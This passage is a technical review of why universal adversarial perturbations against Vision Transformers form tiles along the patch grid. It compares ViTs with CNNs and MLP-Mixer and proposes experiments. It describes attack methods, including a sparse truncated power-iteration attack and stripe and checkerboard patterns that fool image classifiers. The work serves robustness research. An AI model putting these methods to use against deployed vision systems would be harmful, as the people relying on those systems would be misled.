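Benz and colleagues also saw tiles in UAPs for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. Embeddings of those sizes exclude almost nothing or nothing, so exclusion can't be the general explanation for the tiles. Both models do share non-overlapping patches with DeiT-Ti.

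Even for DeiT-Ti, the limit applies to the gradient and not to the finished perturbation. The sign step and the clipping treat each pixel separately, so they can produce patterns that aren't mixtures of the filters. In the one-dimensional example with a stride of 4, the gradient in each window is a multiple of (−2, 1, 3, −1), but the sign step turns it into (−1, 1, 1, −1). About 18% of that step, measured by its squared length, lies in directions to which the filter doesn't respond. So if an attacker uses sign steps against a model like DeiT-Ti, some of the perturbation's visible texture may have no effect on the model.

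For ViT-B/16, the relative strength of the patterns matters more than their number. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits any matrix E into pixel patterns v_1, v_2 and so on, which are at right angles to one another. E converts each pattern v_k into a token direction u_k, multiplied by a strength s_k. In these terms the gradient is

Eᵀ g_i = Σ_k s_k (u_k · g_i) v_k

If g_i doesn't favour any particular direction, a pattern with ten times the strength of another will typically be ten times as large in the gradient. The dimension of the null space doesn't reflect this, because it counts very weak and very strong patterns alike. An embedding that excludes only two dimensions could still produce gradients that consist mainly of a few dozen patterns.

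Dosovitskiy and colleagues provide a hint that the strengths are uneven. They computed the principal components of the learned embedding filters. These components are the main patterns of variation among the filters and are closely related to the strongest v_k. The top components looked like simple building blocks for the fine detail of a patch. If a few such patterns dominate the gradient, tiles in different places should look like variations on the same textures.

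However, those filters come from ViT-L/32, which turns 3,072 pixel values into 1,024 token values, so it has to discard two thirds of the dimensions. The top components also don't show how quickly the strengths fall off after them. For ViT-B/16, anyone with the published weights could check this with a single decomposition of E.

### The expected frequencies

If all the tiles were identical, the perturbation would contain only the grid frequencies described earlier, the multiples of 14 cycles across the image. A wave that completes k cycles across the image completes k/14 cycles across each of the 14 tiles in a row. If k is a multiple of 14, the wave starts every tile at the same point in its cycle, so the tiles contribute equally to that frequency and their contributions add up. For any other k, the starting point shifts from one tile to the next, and the contributions cancel exactly.

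In symbols, the strength of frequency k along the row is

F(k) = T(k) · Σ_m e^(−2πikm/14), with m running from 0 to 13

where T(k) is the contribution of the first tile. The sum is 14 if k is a multiple of 14 (including k = 0, the average brightness) and zero otherwise. The texture of the tile determines, through T(k), how much energy each grid frequency receives. Smooth tiles favour the lower ones and finely textured tiles the higher ones.

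In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical numbers of cycles must both be multiples of 14. Only 256 of the 50,176 frequencies meet this condition. The sign step and the clipping can change the heights of the peaks but can't move them off these frequencies, because both map equal pixel values to equal values.

When the tiles differ, one can write each tile t_i as the average tile t̄ plus a deviation. The deviations cancel out over the whole image at each position within the patch, so they contribute nothing to the grid frequencies. All the energy there comes from the average tile. Its share of the total is

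share = 196 ‖t̄‖² / Σ_i ‖t_i‖²

where ‖t‖² is the sum of the squared values in a tile. The share is 1 if the tiles are identical. If they are unrelated, it is about 1/196, which is also the proportion of all frequencies that lie on the grid. It therefore measures how closely the attack came to the ideal case in which every place receives the same gradient. If the tiles differ only gradually, much of the remaining energy should be close to the peaks. Tiles whose contrast rises and falls once across the image, for example, would produce extra energy at 13 and 15 cycles, on either side of the peak at 14.

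In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) justify moving from the gradient to frequencies by proving that the Fourier transform of a model's gradient with respect to its input pixels gives its gradient with respect to each frequency. They also found that the spectra of image-specific perturbations closely resembled those of the gradients. In their comparison, a ViT was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, whereas the sensitivity of ResNet-18 and two other CNNs fell off at high frequencies.

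But their measurements can't confirm the peaks. They added up the power in rings around the centre of the spectrum, which can hide a grid. They also computed a spectrum for each of 1,000 images before averaging, so the content of each image remained in the result. To test the prediction for UAPs, one would have to average the gradients first, then transform the average and keep the horizontal and vertical frequencies separate.

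## Are the centres or the edges of patches more sensitive?

The shared embedding explains why similar textures recur from patch to patch, but where a perturbation should be strongest within a patch depends partly on the learned weights. If e_j is column j of E, the weights that connect pixel value j of a patch to the token, then the gradient at that pixel value is e_j · g_i. A position with larger weights will therefore tend to have a larger gradient in every patch. A perturbation could have strong centres separated by faint frames if such positions lie in the middle of the patch, or lines along the patch boundaries if they lie at the edge.

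One paper found that patch centres are more sensitive, but another computed an attack whose altered pixels seemed to lie where patches meet, which suggests that the edges are more sensitive.

### Maps of average sensitivity

Deng and Zhou summed gradients over 1,000 images to make what they call "perturbation sensitivity distribution maps". In the maps for many published ViTs, pixels at the centre of each patch had higher values than those at the edges. The same was true for a Swin transformer, whose patches are only 4 pixels wide.

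A ViT normally starts training with random weights that favour no position, so a centre bias has to develop during training. In preliminary experiments, Deng and Zhou saw this happen when they trained a ViT from scratch on ImageNet with common settings (the Adam optimiser, a penalty on large weights and a cap on the size of the gradient). The value at the patch centre gradually rose above the values at the edges, whether they implemented the patch embedding as a convolution or as a fully connected layer. The bias also appeared with some other training methods, but they could train ViTs that had different maps. The centre bias is therefore common, but cutting an image into patches doesn't make it inevitable.

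Such a bias could produce patch contours under plain gradient steps, as Deng and Zhou suspect, because pixels with larger gradients change faster. But UAPs are usually trained with sign steps, which ignore the gradient's size, so weak edge gradients would matter only if their sign kept changing from batch to batch. The edge pixels would then move back and forth around zero while the centre pixels reached the perturbation limit, leaving greyish frames in an amplified picture.

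Other studies of ViT gradients confirm that there is a grid, but not that it peaks at the centres. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, wanted clean heat maps of the pixels behind a prediction. They treated each layer as a linear map that depends on the input:

F(X) = L(X)X + B

The derivative of such a layer has two parts, one from L(X) itself and one from how L changes with X. They dropped the second part because it made the maps unstable, but the remaining maps often still had grid-like artefacts that were consistent across images. They attribute these artefacts to the patch embedding and to how attention routes information.

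To suppress the artefacts, Wróbel and colleagues rotated the image by small angles, computed a map for each version, rotated the maps back and averaged them. The patch grid doesn't rotate with the image, so its traces end up in different places when the maps are rotated back, and averaging blurs them. Summing gradients over many unrotated images reinforces the traces, because the grid is in the same place each time.

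*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared ViT-B/16 with two ResNets, using maps of pixel influence between pairs of training and test images. The ViT's maps consistently had a patchwise structure, and the values often looked uniform within each patch once the colour channels were combined. A centre bias evidently doesn't stand out in every kind of gradient map, although the gradient formula doesn't require uniform values, since every pixel position has its own weights.

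### A sparse attack that follows the grid

The evidence for edges comes from *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024). They computed universal perturbations that alter only 5% of the pixels but can change each by the full brightness range. These perturbations exceed the usual budget of 10/255, and the altered pixels are plainly visible as coloured dots.

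The method extends one by Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, which attacks a hidden layer instead of the final label. The idea is that a large enough disturbance in an early layer will grow or persist through the later ones and change the prediction. If h(x) is the output of the chosen layer for image x, then for a small perturbation δ,

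h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J(x) δ

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each hidden value changes with each input value. The attacker looks for the δ that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of images:

maximise Σ_x ‖J(x) δ‖_q^q, subject to ‖δ‖∞ = 1 and at most k altered pixels

‖v‖_q^q is the sum of |v|^q over all entries of v. With q = 1, it is the total absolute change in the layer. A large q gives more weight to the hidden values that change most. Without the limit on altered pixels, the solution is called a generalised leading singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, and it depends on how one measures the size of δ and of the change.

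The matrices are far too large to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that a single layer of the CNN VGG-19 would need about 30 terabytes for 64 images. But automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by J or by its transpose without ever writing J down, and those two products are all the algorithm needs. For q = 1, the sparse version, called truncated power iteration, works as follows:

1. Start with a random δ.
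2. For each image, compute J(x)δ, the change that δ would cause in the layer.
3. Replace each entry of that change with its sign.
4. Multiply by J(x)ᵀ and add up the results over the images. This gives each pixel a score for how much it could reinforce the current change.
5. Keep the k pixels with the largest scores in absolute value and set the others to zero.
6. Set the remaining values to +1 or −1, according to the signs of their scores.
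7. Repeat from step 2, gradually lowering k to its final value.

The algorithm lowers k gradually because abrupt truncation can leave it stuck at a poor solution.

Kuvshinova and colleagues used 256 images to compute each perturbation and searched over layers, values of q and block sizes. For both ViT-base and DeiT-base (a ViT with a different training recipe), attacking the first encoder layer with q = 1 and altering 2,509 individual pixels worked best. For ViT-base, the altered pixels formed a "quasi-regular grid repeating the locations of the patch junctions".

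| Model | Sparse, single pixels | Sparse, 4 × 4 blocks | Sparse, 8 × 8 blocks | All pixels, budget 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | 52.5% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 26.0% |
| DeiT-base | 43.4% | 22.4% | 15.6% | 31.1% |
| ResNet101 | 89.9% | 94.6% | 83.5% | 50.1% |

The values are fooling rates on test images when the attacker has full access to the model. The last column is for the older method of Khrulkov and Oseledets. The sparse perturbations were allowed much larger changes per pixel, so comparing them with that column doesn't show that sparsity itself makes an attack stronger.

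The word "junctions" could mean the boundaries between patches or only the corners where four patches meet. The outermost ring of a 16 × 16 patch has 60 pixels, including four at the corners. Altering 5% of all pixels changes about 13 per patch, which is more than enough to cover the corners but only about a fifth of the ring. The grid therefore can't be made of solid lines along every boundary, but it could be made of dotted lines or small clusters at the corners.

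A bright dot beside a patch boundary changes the contents of its own patch, so an attack on patch edges is consistent with the blind spot that Hu and colleagues found for contrast lying exactly between patches.

### Does the drop with blocks point to the edges?

When pixels had to change in 4 × 4 blocks, the fooling rate fell by more than two thirds for ViT-base and by about half for DeiT-base. This drop would make sense if the sensitive pixels lay on thin lines. If the blocks sit on a fixed grid, as the algorithm's formula for counting them suggests, no block crosses a boundary between 16-pixel patches. Even a block in the corner of a patch has only 7 of its 16 pixels in the patch's outermost ring, so most of the altered pixels lie outside it.

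Another possible explanation is the number of tokens that the attack reaches. The 4 × 4 attack changed 157 blocks, so it left at least 39 of the 196 patches untouched, while 2,509 single pixels could reach all of them. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, studied attacks that alter up to 16 pixels in a single image, and suggest that scattered pixels are more effective because they corrupt more tokens. Against CLIP ViT-B/32, 16 scattered pixels produced a chosen wrong label for 68% of images, compared with 50% for a compact block. However, scattered pixels were also more effective against the CNN ResNet-50, and a block was slightly better against AltCLIP, which uses a larger ViT.

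The 8 × 8 results also make the number of tokens a less convincing explanation. At 5% of the pixels, the attack can change only about 39 blocks, so it reaches at most 39 patches instead of 157. Yet the fooling rate for ViT-base fell only from 15.4% to 14.5%. For DeiT-base it fell from 22.4% to 15.6%, so the number of tokens may still matter there.

This comparison may not fully support either explanation. Kuvshinova and colleagues used the layer and q that worked best for single pixels in the ViTs, and didn't choose them again for each block size. A layer better suited to blocks might have reduced the drop. Such fixed settings can apparently give erratic results, since the fooling rate for the CNN InceptionV3 fell from 85.0% to 22.4% with 4 × 4 blocks, then rose to 77.7% with 8 × 8 blocks.

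### How could both findings be right?

No one appears to have tested the following explanations. They are hypotheses, and more than one could be true.

Gradients may cancel when they are summed with their signs, but not when their absolute values are summed. Suppose that an edge pixel has a gradient of +5 on 500 images and −5 on another 500, while a centre pixel has +1 on all 1,000. The signed sums are 0 for the edge and 1,000 for the centre, while the sums of absolute values are 5,000 and 1,000. The centre would look more sensitive on a map of signed sums, and the edge would on a map of absolute values.

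The sparse attack's objective adds up the size of the change in each image, so a pixel that pushes the hidden values up in one image and down in another still counts in full. For an ordinary UAP, though, the signed sum matters, because the attack loop averages signed gradients.

This explanation assumes that Deng and Zhou kept the gradients' signs when summing them. They don't specify whether they took absolute values first, and both practices exist. For instance, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) sums absolute values over the colour channels in its gradient maps.

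In Deng and Zhou's maps made from photographs, patches near the border of the image had more influence than those in the middle, even though the main object is often in the middle. They think self-attention may be responsible, since it spreads information across the whole image. But the pattern may also be a sign of cancellation, because gradients on the object probably vary more from photograph to photograph and so would cancel more in a signed sum.

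**The sparse attack may choose pixels that work well together.** Suppose that altering one pixel changes the hidden layer by a, and altering another changes it by b. With q = 2, the objective for both together is

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2 a · b

The last term is large if the two pixels change the layer's output in the same direction. Thirteen altered pixels in a patch form 78 pairs, so these terms can outweigh the effects of the individual pixels. Edge pixels could then have a larger combined effect than centre pixels, even if each is less sensitive on its own. The formula is different for q = 1, which the best attacks used, but pixels can still reinforce or cancel one another.

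The sparse attack is also meant to disturb the first encoder layer, whereas the sensitivity maps describe the whole model. With the same embedding weights, different pixel positions can be the most sensitive, depending on which token directions matter in the layers after the embedding. The Jacobian describes only small changes, whereas the attack applies changes as large as the brightness range allows, so the best positions for a small change may not be the best for a large one.

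Training affects the sensitivity map, so the ViT-base model that Kuvshinova and colleagues attacked may have more sensitive edges than most of the models that Deng and Zhou examined. In that case, the two results would not conflict.

The altered pixels may not be at the junctions between patches, where they appear to be. Altering a few pixels at the centre of every patch would also produce a regular grid with a spacing of 16 pixels. In a small picture, that spacing is much easier to see than the position of the dots relative to the patch boundaries. Kuvshinova and colleagues identified the junctions by eye and do not report how many altered pixels fall at each position.

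### A measurement that would decide

To settle the question, an experiment would need to compute all of these quantities for the same trained model and group pixels by their position within a patch. Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026) provide a convenient notation for this grouping in *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*. They divide each pixel's row and column numbers by the patch width and keep the remainders (a, b). Pixels with the same remainders belong to the same "phase". A model with 16×16-pixel patches has 256 phases, one for each position in the patch.

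If h_n(p) is the gradient at pixel p on image n, the experiment would calculate three values for each phase:

- signed sensitivity: the average of |Σ_n h_n(p)| over the pixels in the phase
- absolute sensitivity: the average of Σ_n |h_n(p)| over the same pixels
- the number of pixels in the phase that the sparse attack alters

If the centre bias appears in the signed map, the hypotheses predict different results for the other two values.

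| Hypothesis | Absolute sensitivity highest at | Sparse attack alters mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gradients cancel at the edges | Edges | Edges |
| Sparse attack favours pixels that work together | Centres | Edges |
| Models differ | Centres | Centres, but edges in other models |
| Grid misplaced by eye | Centres | Centres, including in the original model |

The outermost ring of a patch contains 60 of its 256 positions, so if the sparse attack placed its pixels at random, about 23.4% of them would fall there. With 2,509 pixels placed independently, a share above about 26% would be unlikely by chance.

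Measuring the length of each column e_j would also help, and it requires only the published weights. The filter components that Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed don't give the total weight at each position. If the columns are longest at the centre, the embedding contributes to the centre bias. If they are all about equally long, the bias must come from the directions that the later layers favour.

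Finally, the experiment should repeat the measurements with the grid moved by 8 pixels in both directions, which puts pixels that were at the centres of patches at the corners. A bias that comes from the patches should move with the grid. Shifting the grid doesn't require retraining. Kubaty and colleagues ran trained ViTs on all the shifted grids at once, linking the grids through a shared classification token and correcting that token's attention weights. The accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers rose by up to 1.13 percentage points.

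## Why do perturbations for convolutional networks look different?

A ViT applies the same patch embedding to every patch, which is why its perturbations tend to repeat every 16 pixels. A CNN likewise applies its filters across the whole image, so its perturbations should repeat too, but without the 16-pixel spacing. Benz and colleagues show this in a toy experiment with vertical and horizontal stripes.

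The perturbations for the CNN and the fully connected network had stripes instead of the ViT's square patches. The CNN's stripes covered the whole image and ran in the direction of the other class's stripe. The fully connected network's perturbation had mainly one such stripe, in the centre, where the stripe is in the other training image.

| Network | Parameters | Length of perturbation, C&W attack | Length of perturbation, DDN attack |
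|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.59 million | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 4.82 million | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 4.88 million | 27.82 | 59.99 |

Both attacks search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, so a longer one means the network is harder to fool. A third attack, which used the same length limit of 40 for every network, gave pictures similar to those from the first two, so the difference in length doesn't explain the difference in appearance.

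Benz and colleagues attribute the CNN's repeated stripes to shift-invariance, which means moving the image doesn't change the network's answer. They also suspect that shift-invariance makes CNNs easier to fool, but concede that "this link is vague". The first claim has much better support, because it follows from how a CNN works.

### Why repetition pays

A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so its response to a stripe moves with the stripe. Many CNNs then average the responses over all positions before choosing a label, which discards the stripe's position. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel. In the toy experiment, it was trained only on stripes in the centre, so nothing in its training taught it to respond to stripes elsewhere.

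Suppose that a faint texture of strength a, placed at one spot, raises the score of the wrong class by a, and that the effects of several copies add up. To raise the score by A, an attacker can use one copy of strength A or n copies of strength A/n. The overall length of the perturbation with n copies is proportional to

√n · (A/n) = A/√n

so a hundred copies reduce the length to a tenth. With the per-pixel budget used for UAPs, the case for repetition is even simpler, since changing one part of the image uses up none of the budget elsewhere.

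*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) analyzes an extreme case with only two training images, a white dot and a black dot on grey. If grey is 0 and the white dot is 1, an attacker can fool a fully connected network only by erasing the dot, which takes a change of length 1. But a linear classifier that ignores position can use only the total brightness. Lowering each of the d pixels by 1/d cancels the dot's contribution, and the length of that change is 1/√d, or about 0.004 for an image 224 pixels wide. CNNs trained on the two images came close to this prediction. The best perturbation here is as repetitive as possible, with the same change at every pixel.

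The two stripe images differ only in orientation, so the CNN can't tell them apart by total brightness. It has to detect the direction of the edges, which is presumably why its perturbation contains stripes rather than an even shade.

For a UAP, shift-invariance has another consequence. Let T_s move an image by s pixels, with whatever leaves on one side coming back on the other. If f is fully shift-invariant, then

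f(x + T_s δ) = f(T_s(T_−s x + δ)) = f(T_−s x + δ)

Shifting the perturbation therefore has the same effect as shifting the photograph the opposite way. If such shifts don't change the overall statistics of the photographs, every shifted copy of a UAP has the same fooling rate as the original. Neither the network nor the data then restricts the texture to particular rows and columns of pixels.

A ViT without position embeddings has this symmetry only when s is a whole number of patches. Any other shift moves part of each tile across a patch boundary into the neighbouring token. The ViT's perturbation can repeat for the same reason as the CNN's, but its repeating unit is the contents of a patch, in a fixed position relative to the patch grid.

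### How shift-invariant are real CNNs?

Most CNNs reduce the size of the image in steps, and each step weakens the symmetry. Singla and colleagues note that even with borders that wrap around, the invariance is exact only for shifts by a multiple of the product of the strides. ResNet-50 halves the width five times, so its shifts must be multiples of 32 pixels. In this strict sense, it has a coarser lattice than ViT-B/16, whose patches are 16 pixels wide.

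Yet Benz and colleagues report no tiles, 32 pixels wide or otherwise, in their UAPs for ResNets. This is probably because ResNet-50 reduces the width gradually, halving it each time, with filter windows that overlap at nearly every stage. Neighbouring pixels therefore get their gradients from almost the same positions in the later layers. The first reductions can still leave fine patterns with a period of two or four pixels, as in the stride example. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* also describes a less organised fine pattern in gradients and attributes it to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Which pixel holds that value varies with the image, so this pattern needn't be regular.

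Image borders also break the symmetry. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanic (2020) list border and padding effects among the causes, alongside the downsampling that their method corrects. Most CNNs surround the image with zeros, so a filter near the edge receives different input from one in the middle. The texture of a UAP may therefore change near the edges.

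The predictions of ViTs are only slightly less shift-invariant than those of CNNs. Singla and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same label to two shifted versions of a photograph, and found rates of 83.5% for ViT-B/16 and 78.1% for ViT-B/32, compared with 87.2% and 88.3% for two ResNets with the same pretraining. AlexNet, an early CNN, also scored 78.1%. A ViT can evidently learn to give a shifted photograph the same label while its gradients still follow the patch grid. The appearance of a perturbation depends on how the gradient reaches the pixels, and the consistency of the labels is only weak evidence about that.

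Whether shift-invariance makes a network easier to fool depends on the data. In their cleanest test, Singla and colleagues trained one-layer networks on handwritten digits and changed only the width of the wrap-around border. This raised the networks' consistency under shifts from 18% to 98%, and the more consistent networks were less robust. But on artificial data made of waves, the shift-invariant CNN was harder to fool than the fully connected network. The CNN's shorter perturbation in the stripe experiment may therefore not carry over to photographs.

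### Stripes and checkerboards without optimisation

If shared filters reward repetition, a simple repeated pattern should fool a CNN even if nobody has fitted it to the network. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, derived which patterns to try. Let a wave with k cycles across a row of N pixels pass through a filter with weights w_m. The output at position n is

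Σ_m w_m e^(2πik(n+m)/N) = (Σ_m w_m e^(2πikm/N)) · e^(2πikn/N)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number that depends only on k and the filter. A second layer multiplies it again. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that in a stack of such layers, with stride 1, wrap-around borders and no nonlinear steps, a single wave covering the whole image is always among the inputs that the network amplifies most.

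A stride of s mixes waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of N/s, where N is the image width in pixels. For an image 224 pixels wide and a stride of 2, each group of mixed waves contains two frequencies per direction, 112 cycles apart. The patch embedding of ViT-B/16 has a stride of 16, so each group contains 16 frequencies per direction, spaced 14 cycles apart like the grid frequencies. Sixteen waves can add up to a detailed tile with sharp edges, whereas two can only add an alternation from one pixel to the next.

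Real CNNs are not linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction by adding a single wave to ImageNet photographs, with the usual perturbation budget of 10/255.

| Network | Random noise | One fixed wave | Best ready-made UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
| ResNet | 8.5% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| VGG | 11.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 56.0% |

The values are fooling rates. For the last column, Tsuzuku and Sato picked the most effective UAP for each network from those that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published. A single wave fooled the networks roughly two thirds to four fifths as often as these UAPs. They chose the wave's frequency by testing waves on these four networks, so the attack required some searching, but only over two whole numbers. On smaller datasets, a fully connected network mostly lacked the CNNs' strong sensitivity to particular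 waves, which suggests that the sensitivity comes from the architecture rather than the images.

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) skipped even that search. They added plain stripes or a checkerboard to photographs and measured the average accuracy of eight CNNs. In a second version, they also removed the finest detail from each photograph, keeping the total change within the budget.

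| Pattern | Accuracy left | Accuracy left, fine detail also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% | 48.1% |
| Horizontal stripes | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% | 20.8% |

The checkerboard reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 3.1%, but SENet's only to 50.5%. On average, it lowered accuracy more than the best method in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020), which left an average accuracy of 31.2%. That method also works without access to the target model or its training data, but it first has to train a substitute model on a few images. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later reported an average success rate of 98.13% against ten ImageNet models, using a method that, like the checkerboard, needs no training.

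The stripe and checkerboard tests used a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, which is two and a half times the customary budget. The comparison with noise may also be uneven, because a two-valued pattern uses the full budget at every pixel and so has three times the mean squared strength of noise spread evenly over the allowed range. Even so, a gap of more than 30 percentage points between noise and either kind of stripe is hard to attribute to strength alone.

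Optimised UAPs have much more complex textures than stripes and checkerboards, and can imitate the texture of a particular class. Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed one for the CNN VGG16 without choosing a target class, and the network labelled 90.1% of all images "brain coral", an animal whose surface is a maze of winding grooves. The images that kept their original labels tended to have more edges and contrast, such as repetitive patterns, which fits the idea that the perturbation's texture competes with the photograph's. The favoured label changed when they computed the UAP from images of a different class, so it doesn't depend on the network alone.

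None of the networks in these tests was a ViT, so the tests can't show that repeated patterns harm only CNNs. Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a checkerboard against three defences for CNNs and obtained error rates of 53% to 73%. Its squares were 16 pixels wide, the same width as the patches of ViT-B/16. A blocky pattern can evidently fool a CNN too, which makes blocks a less reliable sign of a ViT. ViTs differ in that ordinary optimisation produces blocks even when the method doesn't specify them.

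### Do the two families respond to different frequencies?

Another explanation is that CNNs rely on fine detail and ViTs on coarse structure, so attacks on them produce different textures. Benz and colleagues tested this reliance on clean photographs. When they removed high frequencies, CNNs lost accuracy more sharply than ViTs. For example, a ResNet-50 with extra pretraining was more accurate than ViT-L/16 when most frequencies remained, but less accurate when only the lowest did. When they removed low frequencies, ViTs lost accuracy most sharply.

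*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, by Kim, Kim and Lee, studies adversarial attacks. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The attack changes either the magnitudes, the phases or the pixel values. In each case, it searches for a small change to the image that makes the model's loss large.

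The pixel attack was the most effective against the two ResNets, while the phase attack was the most effective against the ViTs and Swin. Kim and colleagues found that restricting the phase attack to high frequencies made it stronger against ResNet-50, but left it weaker against ViT-B than a low-frequency or unrestricted attack. They also combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B classified these hybrids by the photograph that supplied the phases in 33.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50.

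Phase carries much of the information about where edges are, so these results suggest that ViT-B depends more on the layout of shapes. But we can infer little from them about what a UAP looks like, because a phase attack doesn't produce one fixed pattern to add to every image. The same phase shift changes the pixels of two photographs differently, because the wave it shifts is stronger in one than in the other.

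In more recent tests with four kinds of attack and three sets of small images, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same general tendency, with middle and high frequencies the most harmful to CNNs and low and middle frequencies the most harmful to transformers. But when they trained CNNs on adversarial examples, a common defence, low and middle frequencies became harmful to those CNNs too. Training can therefore change which frequencies a network is vulnerable to without any change in its architecture.

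Differences in training complicate comparisons between ready-made models. The ResNets that Kim and colleagues studied were trained only on ImageNet, while most of the transformers were first pretrained on a larger dataset. The researchers report similar trends for models with the same pretraining data, but the training recipe also mattered. DeiT-S, a small ViT trained partly to imitate a CNN, was vulnerable to the pixel attack much as the ResNets were. When trained without this imitation, it was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other ViTs. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, warns that early claims about the robustness of ViTs were often based on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs.

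Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, avoided much of this problem by training their own models on CIFAR-10. They stopped training a ResNet-18 at about 80% accuracy, the same level as their ViTs. The image-specific perturbations for all the ViTs still had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet. Among the ViTs, smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations.

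In their other experiments, they traced the difference to two properties of convolutions, small filters and shared weights. A filter only a few pixels wide can't respond to only a narrow band of frequencies, so some of its response spreads to high frequencies. When they kept the filters small but gave every position its own weights, the perturbations had less energy at high frequencies. The published version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extends these tests to five datasets. The tendency toward high frequencies held where fine detail was useful for the task, but the results differed for MNIST and FashionMNIST, two sets of simple grey images.

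Ortega Caro and colleagues made the same change to the ViT, giving each patch its own embedding weights, and the frequencies of the perturbations fell further. The versions with 4-pixel patches give the fairest comparison because their accuracies were almost equal, at 80.1% and 80.2%. So a shared embedding shifts the frequencies of a ViT's perturbations in the same direction as shared filters shift those of a CNN's. But the measurements were averages over rings of the spectrum, so they can't show whether the tiles became less alike.

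The contrast between high and low frequencies also may not apply to UAPs, since almost all of the evidence for it comes from image-specific attacks. Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet CNNs were most sensitive to middle-frequency waves and fairly robust to the highest frequencies, and that the published UAPs for CNNs appeared to exploit the low and middle range. Other studies associate roughly the same range with ViTs.

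MLP-Mixer provides the clearest evidence that frequency preferences don't determine whether a UAP has tiles. In the filtering tests by Benz and colleagues, its accuracy followed a trend more like the CNNs' than the ViTs'. Yet its UAPs had tiles, as the ViTs' did, though the texture inside them was rougher.

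## Does the pattern come from the patches or from self-attention?

A ViT cuts the image into separate patches and relates them by self-attention. A ResNet does neither, so comparing the two models can't show whether the patches or the self-attention produce the tiles. MLP-Mixer is a useful control because it uses patches but not self-attention.

MLP-Mixer turns each patch into a token with a shared linear map, as a ViT does. Its layers alternate two small fully connected networks, one that mixes information across patches and one that processes each patch separately. MLP-Mixer uses the same mixing weights for every image, whereas a ViT computes new ones for each image.

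Benz and colleagues also saw tiles in the UAPs for MLP-Mixer, which has no self-attention, so self-attention isn't necessary for the tiles. We would expect this from the chain rule, because the gradient on patch i is still Eᵀ g_i and only the layers that produce g_i are different.

| | Separate patches | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | ViT: tiles | ViT with a convolutional first stage: apparently no published UAP |
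| No self-attention | MLP-Mixer: tiles | ResNet: no tiles reported |

This suggests that the patches cause the pattern, but one comparison doesn't prove it. ViTs and MLP-Mixer share other features that ResNets lack, such as keeping the same number of tokens from the first layer to the last. The control also doesn't rule out that attention strengthens or changes the tiles in a ViT.

Benz and colleagues have "no clear explanation" for the rougher texture of MLP-Mixer's tiles. It could come from the embedding filters in E, from the way g_i combines them, or from the training data, since the ViTs were trained on a larger dataset. The researchers also attacked ViTs trained only on MLP-Mixer's dataset, but they used image-specific perturbations and left these ViTs out of the UAP comparison.

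MLP-Mixer also misclassified over 95% of images under UAPs computed on ResNets, so a perturbation doesn't need tiles to fool the model. The optimisation produces tiles when it has access to MLP-Mixer's own gradients.

### Changing only the first layer

Testing the ViTs that Xiao and colleagues built with overlapping 3 × 3 filters would fill the empty cell in the table. If separate patches cause the tiles, the tiles should be much weaker in UAPs for these models, because pixels on both sides of a former patch boundary would receive gradients from the same tokens.

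The opposite test gives a CNN separate patches. Croce and Hein (2022) built such a network in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, while studying the steps between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer CNN. One step replaces the overlapping filters at the start of the network with non-overlapping ones. They trained each version normally and then on adversarial examples, and measured its accuracy under image-specific attacks.

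| Network | Clean images | Limit on each pixel | Limit on overall length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| ResNet-50 with separate patches | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |

The new first layer more than doubled accuracy under attacks with a limited overall length, but hardly affected the other two figures. A patch embedding can therefore change how a network responds to perturbations even without attention. The table doesn't show what the perturbations looked like, but these two networks would be a good pair for comparing UAPs. If the patches cause the pattern, the modified network's UAP should show a fine grid with a period equal to the patch width.

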